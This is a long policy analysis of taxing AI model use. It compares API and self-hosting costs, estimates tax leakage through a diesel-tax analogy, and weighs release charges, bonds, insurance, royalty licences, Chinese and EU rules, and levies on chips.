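c = H × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × v × u)

An API charges p per million tokens. A tax at rate t raises this to p(1 + t), provided the seller passes all of it on to the customer. If staff cost k per million tokens, self-hosting is cheaper when

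c + k < p(1 + t)

Leaving staff aside for now, the two options cost the same when utilisation equals

u* = H × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × v × p × (1 + t))

For example, a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models) might rent for $20 an hour and produce 10,000 tokens a second at full load. That is 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.56 per million. The table compares this server with an API that charges $1 per million tokens, assuming a 730-hour month.

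| Tax rate | API price with tax | Break-even utilisation | Break-even tokens per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 56% | 14.6 billion |
| 2% | $1.02 | 54% | 14.3 billion |
| 10% | $1.10 | 51% | 13.3 billion |
| 50% | $1.50 | 37% | 9.7 billion |
| 200% | $3.00 | 19% | 4.9 billion |

A tax changes which option is cheaper only for users whose utilisation lies between the old and new break-even points. If potential self-hosters' utilisation were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a 2% tax would affect about 1 in 100 of them, a 50% tax about 19 in 100 and a 200% tax about 37 in 100. The spread is probably uneven, because most companies would leave such a server idle at night and at weekends. More of them are therefore likely to have utilisation between 19% and 37% than just below 56%.

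The 3% tax that a typical API seller would owe under H.R. 10044 also puts the break-even at 54%, so a tax of that size should lead very few users to switch to self-hosting. A corrective tax could be much higher. If a government believed that each million tokens caused $2 of expected harm, it would need a 200% tax on this API. A company could then leave its own server idle four-fifths of the time and still save money by self-hosting.

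### Current rents, speeds and prices

The $20 rent is now a little low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that figure for one Nvidia H100 in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53, so eight cost about $22 to $28 an hour. Amazon's cloud service charges $55.04 for an eight-H100 server on demand, according to IntuitionLabs. Cheaper chips exist. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median posted price at $1.60 in November for a group that includes H100s but also older and smaller GPUs. With the speed and API price unchanged, the H100 rents give these break-even points:

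| Rent for eight H100s | No tax | 2% tax | 50% tax | 200% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 an hour (actual transactions) | 61% | 60% | 41% | 20% |
| $28 an hour (median advertised) | 78% | 77% | 52% | 26% |
| $55 an hour (Amazon, on demand) | Never | Never | Never | 51% |

Buying can be cheaper for an organisation that will use the machine for years. The software company Red Hat gives the example of a $500,000 server that lasts four years, which works out at about $10,400 a month, or $14 an hour, before electricity, networking and staff. If this server were as fast as the one in the earlier example, its break-even without a tax would be about 40%.

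The example's speed is low for a small model but plausible for a large one. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured 5,319 output tokens a second from Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single H100 at 16 bits, and 9,271 at 8 bits. Eight chips, each running its own copy, would produce roughly 43,000 to 74,000. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model with 47 billion parameters, produced 4,454 to 7,524 on two chips, which suggests 18,000 to 30,000 on eight. A model that needs all eight chips to fit in memory would probably be slower than either, and 10,000 is a reasonable guess.

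These speeds include only output tokens. Each of Patil's test requests had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, so including both would triple the speeds. APIs also charge for input, usually at a lower price, so the comparison is valid only if p and v cover the same tokens.

API prices vary far more than rents. The AI consultancy ML6 (2026) lists July prices per million tokens for a mix of 70% input and 30% output. The large Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $1.57 on OpenRouter and GPT-OSS-120B cost less than 7 cents there, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 cost $12.50. ML6 estimates that a small self-hosted model costing $3,800 a month breaks even with GPT-5.5 at about 300 million tokens a month and with GPT-OSS-120B at more than 50 billion.

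For the larger open model, GLM-5.2, ML6 budgets $35,000 a month for self-hosting without a backup and $75,000 with one. At the OpenRouter price, a company would need to process about 22 billion tokens a month to break even without a backup, or 48 billion with one. A 50% tax would lower those volumes to about 15 billion and 32 billion, which is still a lot of text for one company. ML6's budgets include running costs that the $20 server leaves out, so the running example somewhat understates the cost of self-hosting.

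Because API prices vary so widely, a flat corrective tax of $2 per million tokens would add 16% to the price of GPT-5.5, about 128% to GLM-5.2 and about 3,000% to GPT-OSS-120B. The push towards self-hosting would therefore be strongest for customers of cheap open-weight models, who can download the model they have been buying. A tax on the value of tokens would raise all three prices by the same percentage, but it would tax a token from a cheap model less than one from an expensive model, and there is no obvious reason to think the cheaper token does less harm.

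### Idle machines

Patil, an engineer at the insurance company GEICO who did this research independently, also measured how much idle time costs. Patil sent between 1 and 200 requests a second to three open-weight models, each at two levels of precision, on H100s that cost $6.98 an hour. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, cost $7.60 per million output tokens at one request a second, $0.79 at 10 and $0.31 at 100. Qwen3-30B-A3B at 8 bits cost 36 times as much per output token at the lightest load as at the heaviest.

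The formula implies that cost rises in proportion as utilisation falls. Patil adds a measure of how much traffic it takes to fill a chip, which is more than most organisations have. One request a second is 86,400 a day, while an office of 50 people who each send 50 requests a day sends 2,500. Renting one H100 around the clock at $6.98 an hour would cost the office $168 a day. If its requests were the size of Patil's, sending them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, would cost about $13 a day at the list prices that ML6 gives. The tax would have to exceed 1,100% before the rented chip was cheaper.

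Patil's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* compares self-hosting to renting a car and using an API to calling a rideshare. Renting makes sense for a two-week road trip but not for one trip to the shops. By this logic, a tax would mainly push organisations with heavy, steady use towards self-hosting.

Many of them can't run a server at full load either, because answers become slow, though overnight jobs don't have this limit. With Llama at its busiest, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than seven seconds for the first token. Patil worked out the cheapest load at which 99% of requests started within 0.3 seconds and then continued at a comfortable pace. Meeting this standard raised the cost per token to between 13% and 91% above the minimum, depending on the model and its precision. The 91% was for Mixtral at 16 bits and corresponds to about 52% utilisation. If the server in the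 running example had the same limit, it could not reach the 56% utilisation needed to break even without a tax, but it could reach the 37% needed with a 50% tax.

The calculation is different for a home computer because its owner bought it for other reasons and pays only for the extra electricity. If a gaming computer draws 400 watts while running a model and power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs 6 cents an hour to run. At 67 tokens a second, it produces a million tokens for about 25 cents. Utilisation hardly matters because the owner can switch the computer off when nobody needs it. Home use is cheaper than the $1 API even without a tax, so something other than price must keep many people with suitable computers on APIs.

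### Reasons other than price

One reason is quality. Nobody can download GPT-5.5 or Claude, so leaving their APIs means changing models. A customer who pays $12.50 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 when GLM-5.2 costs $1.57 is already turning down a saving of about $11. A 2% tax adds 25 cents to the price of GPT-5.5 and is unlikely to change that customer's mind. A 50% tax adds $6.25 and might, but the easiest response is to buy a cheaper model through an API, such as OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Luna, which sold for $2.50. The customer would then pay less tax while still using a taxed API. A good open-weight model makes it easier both to switch to a cheaper API model and to move later to the customer's own hardware.

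Staff costs can affect the choice more than the tax does. Suppose the company with the $20-an-hour server also spends $10,000 a month on part of an engineer's time. This cost doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so it adds the equivalent of $13.70 an hour to the rent. Without a tax, the break-even rises from 56% to 94%, and it would take a tax of about 68% to bring it back to 56%. A company that already employs people to run its servers can add a model at much lower cost, so it is more likely to switch from the API to self-hosting when a tax is introduced.

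Some people self-host for privacy even when it costs more. ML6 advises companies that use fewer than 100 million tokens a month to self-host only if their data cannot leave their own systems, and not to save money. Companies that self-host for this reason would do so without a tax, so they are already counted in s. The tax could still affect a company that wants the privacy but has so far found self-hosting too expensive.

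A chip shortage could hold back everyone who needs to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents and a run on GPUs at cloud companies in spring 2026, partly because demand for open models had soared. By October, rents for the newer H200 had risen 160% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. IntuitionLabs found that the cloud company Runpod raised one of its H100 prices by 21% between August and October. That increase raises the break-even point about ten times as much as a 2% tax lowers it.

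A large tax could worsen the chip shortage. API companies would need fewer chips as customers left, but a self-hoster whose server sits idle most of the day needs more hardware to produce the same number of tokens, so total demand could rise. If a 50% tax caused server rents to rise by 50%, the break-even point between an API and self-hosting would not change. Owners of home computers and existing clusters would not pay the higher rents and could still switch to self-hosting.

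### The leakage rate

When a tax reduces the use of APIs, some of the lost use disappears and some moves elsewhere. The leakage rate, λ, is the part that moves to untaxed routes:

λ = tokens that move to untaxed routes ÷ tokens that leave taxed routes

Suppose a tax reduces API use from 100 billion tokens a day to 80 billion, and 5 billion of the missing 20 billion move to self-hosted machines. The leakage rate λ is then 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. It can differ widely from the untaxed share s. If most current self-hosters are hospitals and hobbyists whose reasons have nothing to do with the tax, s could be 10% while λ is close to zero. But s could be only 1% and λ high if almost everyone uses APIs today and could easily switch to self-hosting.

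No one appears to have measured λ for AI. The American bills have not taken effect, so usage before and after a tax can't be compared. A price rise by one API company is a poor substitute because its customers can switch to a competitor, whereas a tax would apply to the competitor too. Prices also change quickly for other reasons. ML6 cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about tenfold each year since 2021, which would obscure the effect of most taxes. Nobody counts self-hosted tokens, so there would be no record of usage that moved from APIs to self-hosting.

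ML6 claims that a 10% price cut leads people to use 12–18% more tokens. If demand responds equally to price increases, a 2% tax would reduce API use by roughly 2.4–3.6%. ML6 does not explain how it arrived at the range, and models improved greatly while they were getting cheaper, so lower prices probably didn't cause all the growth. The figure also covers only the size of the fall in API use, so it doesn't help estimate λ.

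Self-hosting could make the effect of a tax larger than λ implies. An API customer pays for every extra token, but someone who has rented a server by the month pays nothing more until it is full. A company that moves its daytime work to a server may therefore start running agents on it overnight. These tokens never went through an API, so λ excludes them, even though the tax helped cause them. A corrective tax is supposed to put a price on each additional use, but here it would have moved the user to a server where additional use is free.

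Switching may also be hard to reverse. Once a company has bought a server and learned to run it, only the running costs matter in deciding whether to keep using it. If a legislature repealed the tax three years later, the company might well keep the server until it wore out. A low λ in the first year would be weak evidence about later years, since companies take time to order hardware and train staff.

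### Dyed diesel

Economists have better evidence from diesel. The United States taxes diesel used on roads but not the same fuel used for other purposes, such as heating. Before 1993, a trucking company could buy untaxed diesel and burn it on the road, and inspectors had trouble proving it. In October 1993, the federal government began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel at the point of distribution, so inspectors could detect evasion by looking at the fuel in a truck's tank.

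Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, compared fuel sales before and after the change. Sales of taxed diesel rose by 26%, and sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. People had no reason to drive a quarter more or heat their homes much less that autumn, so most of the shift in sales must have come from fuel that had previously escaped the tax. A rise from 100 to 126 implies that about a fifth of the fuel that should have been taxed had gone untaxed.

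Marion and Muehlegger also calculated that, before the dye, a 10% increase in the tax rate raised revenue by about 6%, and would have raised it by about 8.5% without evasion. This means that taxed sales fell by about 4%, and would have fallen by only 1.5% without evasion. As a rough estimate, then, 63% of the lost sales had moved to untaxed fuel.

That number can't be applied directly to AI. A truck runs as well on heating oil as on taxed diesel, and filling it takes no new skills, while a self-hoster needs a machine and often has to accept a worse model. This should make λ lower for AI than for diesel, at least at first. But burning untaxed diesel on the road was a crime, while self-hosting under a tax on API sales is legal, so companies that would never cheat on fuel tax might readily switch. Diesel shows that leakage above one half is possible when the untaxed product is a close substitute,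 and the best open-weight models are becoming closer substitutes each year.

The dye did not end evasion. Sales of kerosene and jet fuel, two undyed alternatives, rose after its introduction, and Marion and Muehlegger took this as a sign that evaders had found new methods. A government that taxed rented servers as well as APIs should likewise expect some users to buy their own machines. It would also lack a good equivalent of the dye, because untaxed diesel passes through a distributor who can colour it, while tokens generated on a user's own machine may never pass through another company.

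### Moving the tax up the supply chain

A second study of diesel, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016), tested whether prices depend on who remits the tax. In simple economic models they do not, so drivers should bear the same share of the tax whether the petrol station or its supplier remits it. The test was possible because American states collect the tax at different points in the supply chain, and some have moved the point of collection over time.

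When states moved collection of fuel taxes from retailers to companies further up the supply chain, a substantially larger part of the tax showed up in the price at the pump, and revenue rose. Kopczuk and colleagues attribute such differences to opportunities for evasion. A retailer who evades the tax can charge less, so honest competitors have to absorb some of the tax to keep their customers. If the supplier has already paid, the retailer has no tax left to evade. NBER's *Point of Collection and the Pass-Through of Excise Taxes* (2013) points out that the same issue arises when a government decides whether to collect a carbon tax from energy producers or users.

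Self-hosting could hold down API prices, much as tax-dodging retailers held down pump prices. A company that sells access to an open-weight model may absorb part of the tax to keep its largest customers, who could otherwise download the model and run it themselves. If it absorbed half of a 50% tax, the break-even in the running example would be 44% instead of 37%, and fewer customers would leave. Hosts with thin margins could not do this for long. A developer with a popular closed model has less need to absorb the tax, because its customers cannot download the model.

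The finding also gives some support to collecting an AI tax from model developers, chip sellers or compute providers, who are easier to find than self-hosters. But the states' diesel tax was already due on every gallon used on the road, and moving the point of collection only made it harder to avoid. A tax on API sales doesn't cover self-hosted tokens, so collecting from these companies instead would mean taxing something new. It would also be harder to match the tax to use. Each gallon of diesel passes through the supplier once and is burned once, so a tax on the supplier can match use exactly, but when a developer releases a model, nobody knows whether a given copy will produce a thousand tokens or a trillion.

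## Collecting the tax when a model is released

On release day, the developer of a model is at least easy to find. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer observe or trace what people do with them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, which makes anything done beforehand more important. A government could therefore charge the developer at publication for all the untaxed use that will follow:

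release charge = expected harm per token × expected untaxed tokens over the model's life

Suppose a million tokens cause one cent of expected harm, and people will process 10^15 tokens on their own machines before they stop using the model. The charge is then a billion times one cent, or $10 million. OpenAI's API took about four months to process 10^15 tokens in late 2025. The formula excludes tokens sold through APIs because the tax on access already covers them.

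The developer may owe this money even if it earns nothing from the release. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, could afford $10 million because it raised more than $2 billion in May, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. A university laboratory probably could not afford that much. If the harm were $2 per million tokens, the charge would be $2 billion, which is most of what Moonshot raised.

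### Fees, bonds and insurance

A fee is the simplest design. The developer declares the model, the tax office looks up the amount in a schedule, and the developer pays before publishing. With a flat fee, a student would owe as much for a small experiment as a company would for a leading model, so the fee would probably depend on the model's size. At an illustrative $1 million per 100 billion parameters, Moonshot would owe $28 million for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba would owe $270,000 for Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion.

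Size is a poor guide to untaxed use, though. K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so a self-hoster would need twenty H100s just to hold them, and the analysts Reuters cites expect few customers to try. Alibaba claims that the smaller Qwen model can run on a laptop after quantisation (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*). The fee would be about a hundred times higher for K3, even though people mostly use it through taxed hosts. The higher fee could still be right if K3 did far more harm per token, but the government would then need to estimate that harm, and the parameter count would add little to the estimate.

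Developers can also get around a size limit by making smaller models perform better. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, built GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters and claims that it performs as well as models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If Z.ai is right, it could release such a model for $7.5 million in tax, while its competitors would pay $20 million to $30 million for the same performance.

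With a bond, the developer deposits money with the state before release and loses it only if a harm listed in the law occurs. If none has occurred after, say, five years, the state returns the deposit. With a $100 million bond and a 10% chance of forfeiture, the expected loss is $10 million. The developer also goes without the $100 million for five years, which at 5% interest costs it more than $25 million unless the state pays interest on the deposit. The advantage over a fee is that making the model safer improves the developer's chance of getting the money back.

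Mining companies in many countries post similar bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land, and an inspector can check the work after a mine closes. A model has no closing date, and if it first causes serious harm in year six, the developer will already have its deposit back.

Under compulsory insurance, a law would make developers liable for certain harms that their published weights cause to other people, and would require them to buy cover before release. Liability alone does little to restrain a small company. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A developer worth $500 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $500,000 a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year, though it might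 charge less for a model that passed its tests. Insurers might also refuse to sell such a policy at any price, which would turn the requirement into a ban on release.

Premiums can change each year as evidence of harm comes in. But a developer can't recall its weights if the premium doubles, whereas a nuclear operator, who must also carry insurance in many countries, can shut down the reactor. If the developer goes bankrupt and the policy lapses, people can keep running the model, and no one will be left to pay for the damage.

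Bonds and insurance both require someone to prove which model caused the harm. An API provider can watermark its output, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that people who run a model locally can omit or remove such labels. Investigators do sometimes identify the model. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

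Even then, DeepSeek could argue that the hackers would have managed as well with another free model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses this as marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If ten equally capable models are public, the eleventh may add almost no risk, and its developer would owe almost nothing. The report warns that small increases from successive releases can still add up to a large total. A tax office that charged only for marginal harm could charge each developer a small amount and never collect for the total.

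### Royalties and the licences that already demand them

Under a royalty, large commercial users of an open-weight model pay a share of what they earn from it. Some developers already require such users to reach an agreement with them. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its terms required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a licence from Meta (Fortune, 2023). Meta kept the clause for Llama 3.2 and in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. The clause counts users in the month before the model's release, so a company that passes 700 million later seems not to need a licence. Only a few of the largest technology companies could reach that threshold.

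Moonshot's clause affects far more businesses. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, traced how it changed. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required large commercial users to display the model's name. A year later, the licence for K3 required companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. All of a company's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

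Alibaba followed with a threshold of $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the rest of the licence as close to the permissive MIT licence, except that very large products must credit the model.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before release | All smaller companies |
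| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Everyone, though large products must display the name |
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with group revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Smaller sellers and anyone using the model internally |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Sellers of model access or AI work assistants with revenue above $50 million in any 12 months | Smaller sellers |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | Everyone, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence |

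The K3 licence doesn't set a royalty rate. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, and that the parties had not settled how to audit token use. The head of the cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed in an interview with Nellis and Baptista that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot (*Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*).

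Royalties could help a developer pay a release charge. At a 30% royalty rate, Moonshot would collect $10 million once hosts had sold about $33 million of K3 tokens. Willison gives K3's usual price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With 15 input tokens for each output token, the average price is $3.75 per million, so hosts would need to sell about 9 trillion tokens, roughly nine days of OpenRouter's total traffic in late 2025. A popular model could earn back a charge of this size quickly, though an obscure one might never do so.

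But a tax on the royalties themselves would close almost none of the gap. The companies that pay Moonshot sell tokens to customers, so a tax on access already applies to them. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing, whether it owns the servers or rents them. A legislature could extend the royalty to large companies' internal use, but it would have to rely on those companies to report their own usage.

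### What happens after publication

None of these designs makes an extra self-hosted token more expensive. If a developer recovered a $10 million charge by selling a million downloads, each buyer would pay $10 and could then run the model as much as they liked at no further charge. A hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight would have no new reason to switch it off. Royalties do rise with use, but only where a host already counts tokens to bill its customers.

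A release charge can only influence the developer's decision before publication. The developer might keep the weights secret and sell access through an API, where each token is taxable, or remove a dangerous ability before release. Chinese developers have recently done both. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, following a government proposal to restrict exports of such technology. If a release charge had the same effect, it would shrink the tax gap by leaving people fewer good models to download.

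To set the charge correctly, the government would have to forecast both untaxed use and the harm per token. If untaxed use could plausibly be anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 tokens, and harm anywhere from a tenth of a cent to a dollar per million tokens, the charge could be anywhere from $10,000 to $100 billion. A model's popularity is especially hard to predict. Interconnected says that almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until people began finding its models useful for programming.

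A government could avoid forecasting by collecting the tax in instalments based on downloads, but downloads are a poor guide to use. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models, which would come to over $300 million at ten cents each. Insurance premiums can follow the evidence more closely, although insurers have little of it so far. A modest fee is easier to defend if it is meant to pay for safety testing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) treats funding AI oversight as a reason for taxation separate from correcting harm. A government can also work out the cost of testing a model without knowing how many tokens it will produce.

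A tax collected at release needs a rule for modified models. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and other people have made over 300,000 new versions of them. Requiring a fee or a bond for every version would include a student who fine-tuned a model and shared the result. But if all modified versions were exempt, a company could publish a half-trained model for a small fee and let a partner finish it. The European Commission faced a similar problem under the EU's AI Act. Its 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Very few people who fine-tune a model use anywhere near that much.

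Such a rule would work for a fee but not for a bond. Someone who wants to misuse a model can first strip out its safety features, which takes very little computing. If this excused the original developer, the bond would rarely cover deliberate misuse, but otherwise the developer would lose its deposit because of what a stranger did to its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes accountability in such cases as unclear.

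Weights that are already public would escape a new charge. A developer can't withdraw them, and charging it retroactively would punish it for a decision it can't reverse. Royalties have the same problem, because people who downloaded K2 under its old licence can keep hosting it without an agreement. Developers would also have a reason to publish before the charge took effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes this incentive in China's draft export rules, which exclude technology that is already public.

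This problem should fade for most purposes as older models fall behind, because local models improved quickly in the tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. It would persist for fraud and any other harmful use for which a 2025 model is already good enough.

### Developers in China

Many of the leading open-weight developers are outside the reach of the governments considering AI taxes. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) counts four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among the important suppliers. In the United States, OpenAI and Meta have published weights, and Thinking Machines Lab released its first open model in July. An American release charge would apply to these three. If they stopped publishing weights to avoid it, self-hosters could download a Chinese model instead, and untaxed use might hardly fall.

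The American government could try to collect the tax from the website that distributes the model's weights. Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, is an American company and could refuse to host a model until someone had paid the tax. But Alibaba's models are also on ModelScope, a Chinese site, and one person with a copy can supply everyone else.

Royalties give foreign governments a payment to tax when Chinese developers release models. Before K3, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell tokens without a contract with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks courts might treat such a download as an exempt transfer of information, according to Interconnected. A royalty agreement is plainly a business transaction, and it requires the host to send money abroad. If a host sold $100 million of K3 tokens and owed Moonshot 30%, a 10%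 withholding tax on the payment would raise $3 million. But Moonshot could avoid the tax by returning to a free licence, and the tax would raise nothing from models without royalties.

Controlling access to chips gives governments stronger leverage over some companies. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing in overseas data centres, The Business Times reported. Washington could in theory grant those licences only to developers that paid the tax on their releases. Moonshot would find this hard to refuse, because it trains its models on rented computing and prefers overseas providers. The rule contains no such condition, and its purpose is to slow Chinese AI development.

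China's government is in the best position to collect the tax at release, and it has already begun to register some releases. On 16 October, two ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of large models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk, the rule would apply to a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies the same day. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported, citing an account affiliated with state media, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly within a week of the announcement.

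Registration gives China the kind of official record a release charge would need, but the ministries have not attached a charge to it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, explains that the proposal would grant automatic licences for open-source releases. The details could change. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported in late November that the range of activities companies must register was still unsettled.

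If China did charge for releases, it would keep the money and have little reason to base the amount on harm in other countries. Its draft may still help those countries, because the restrictions do not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. A developer that wants to avoid licensing can therefore sell access instead of publishing weights, which would at least give other governments a seller and a sale to tax.

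### The public benefits of open models

Open weights also help people who never pay the developer. Researchers can study the model, small companies can build on it, and security teams can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Economists usually recommend subsidizing activities that benefit others, so a tax on open release could be the opposite of the right policy.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open release, argues that developers can publish model weights too rarely or too readily. A laboratory that profits from selling access may keep its weights secret even when publishing them would do more good, because it earns nothing from the help defenders would get. Another may publish too readily, to make its model an industry standard or to undercut a competitor's product, because the harm from misuse falls on other people. A government therefore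 can't rely on a laboratory's preference to judge whether a particular release is worthwhile.

A government can charge the developer for the harms of a release and pay it for the benefits. Suppose a release would bring the public $30 million in benefits and $10 million in harm, and the developer would earn $5 million. If the government only charges the $10 million, the developer keeps the weights secret and the public misses out on $20 million in net benefits. If the government also pays $30 million for the benefits, the developer publishes the weights.

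A fixed subsidy of $20 million would lead to the same decision but give the developer no reason to reduce the harm. If the developer could spend $3 million to remove an ability that accounts for $6 million of the harm, it would do so under the separate charge, because its bill would fall by $6 million, but under the fixed subsidy it would just lose the $3 million.

This answers the objection in principle, but a government that can't forecast a model's harms will hardly forecast its benefits any better. It would also have to fund the subsidy, and much of the benefit would go to people in other countries. A legislature might well pass the charge without the subsidy, which would discourage some releases that do more good than harm.

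### Duties at release under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows how a law can attach duties to a model's release, though it does not tax models. The duties begin when a company, European or foreign, places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which includes supplying it commercially for free. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

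The Act exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation and information duties but not from those on copyright and training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce any risks it finds, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk, which puts them above the European threshold but well below China's proposed limit of 10^26.

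A release charge could use the same kind of threshold, since a developer knows before publishing roughly how much computing it used. Incident reports would be harder to rely on. An API provider can look for misuse in its own records, but the developer of a downloaded model learns of an incident only if someone else discovers and reports it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence also does not count as open source if it sets a threshold on the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. This appears to rule out Llama 4 and Kimi K3, while Qwen3.8-27B can qualify under Apache 2.0. A release charge with the same exemption would be easier to collect because it would fall on developers that have found a way to earn money from large users. It would also exempt the small, free models that people can most easily run at home.

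## Collecting the tax on hardware

A self-hoster can choose a model from a Chinese developer, or one whose weights became public years ago, but still has to run it on a chip. Only a few companies design chips that run large models well, so a government could collect a tax from them or from importers of their products. Such a tax could cover the whole gap, because owners of private clusters and home computers would pay it in the price of the machine, and people who rent servers would pay it in the rent.

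The government could charge a one-time levy when a company sells the chip or device, based on a guess about how much AI it will run. Or it could charge for actual use, measured by a meter in the chip. European countries have long collected one-time levies on blank tapes and other products that people use to copy music, so a levy on chips would have a precedent. Most of the technology for a meter is still at the research stage.

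### A levy when the chip is sold

The amount of the levy follows from a simple formula:

levy = tax per token × tokens the chip will process over its lifetime

Suppose the tax is $0.02 per million tokens, 2% of the $1 API price in the running example, and chips last four years, or about 126 million seconds. A consumer graphics card runs a model 5% of the time, or a little over an hour a day, and produces 50 tokens a second while doing so. A data-centre GPU produces 1,250 tokens a second, an eighth of the example server's output, and runs at 60% utilisation. The last column uses the corrective tax of $2 per million tokens from the same example.

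| Hardware | Tokens in four years | Levy at $0.02 per million | Levy at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card | 316 million | $6 | $631 |
| Data-centre GPU | 95 billion | $1,893 | $189,000 |

At the lower rate, few buyers would change their plans, because the tax on eight GPUs would add about $15,100, or 3%, to the price of a $500,000 server like the one in Red Hat's example. At the higher rate, the tax would be about three times the price of the server.

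Unlike a charge on the developer at release, a levy on hardware can change a company's choice between an API and self-hosting. Spread over four years, a levy of $1,893 per GPU comes to 5.4 cents an hour, so a compute provider that passed on the full cost would raise the rent of the eight-GPU server from $20 to $20.43 an hour. With this levy and a 2% tax on API sales, the break-even utilisation would be 56%, the same as with neither. With both taxes at the corrective rate, it would be about 59%, compared with 19% under the API tax alone. A company that keeps its server a third full would then find the API cheaper than self-hosting.

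But a levy stops affecting behaviour once the owner has the chip, because each additional token costs only the electricity to produce it. Someone whose graphics card runs agents day and night produces 6.3 billion tokens in four years. They would owe $126 under a tax of $0.02 per million tokens, but the levy is only $6. A company that uses its server 10% of the time pays the same levy as one that uses its server 60% of the time, so it pays six times as much per token.

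Many buyers of graphics cards never run a language model. If one buyer in ten does, a $6.30 levy collects about $57 from nine gamers and $6.30 from the person using AI. The government could divide the expected use among all ten buyers and charge each 63 cents. Revenue would then match the tax due on total use, but the AI user would pay only a tenth of the tax on their own use. At the corrective rate, each gamer would pay $63 for harm that someone else causes.

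The forecast can also go wrong after the sale. If owners switched to mixture-of-experts models that ran ten times as fast, the levy on their cards would be a tenth of what it should have been. A government could raise the levy on new cards, but the old ones would stay in use for years.

### API customers and double taxation

A company that sells API access would pay the levy when it bought chips and the access tax when it sold tokens. In the example, a GPU that produces 95 billion tokens earns about $95,000, and a 2% tax on that revenue adds $1,893. API customers would in effect pay tax twice on the same tokens while self-hosters paid it once, so the levy would do nothing to remove the API's disadvantage.

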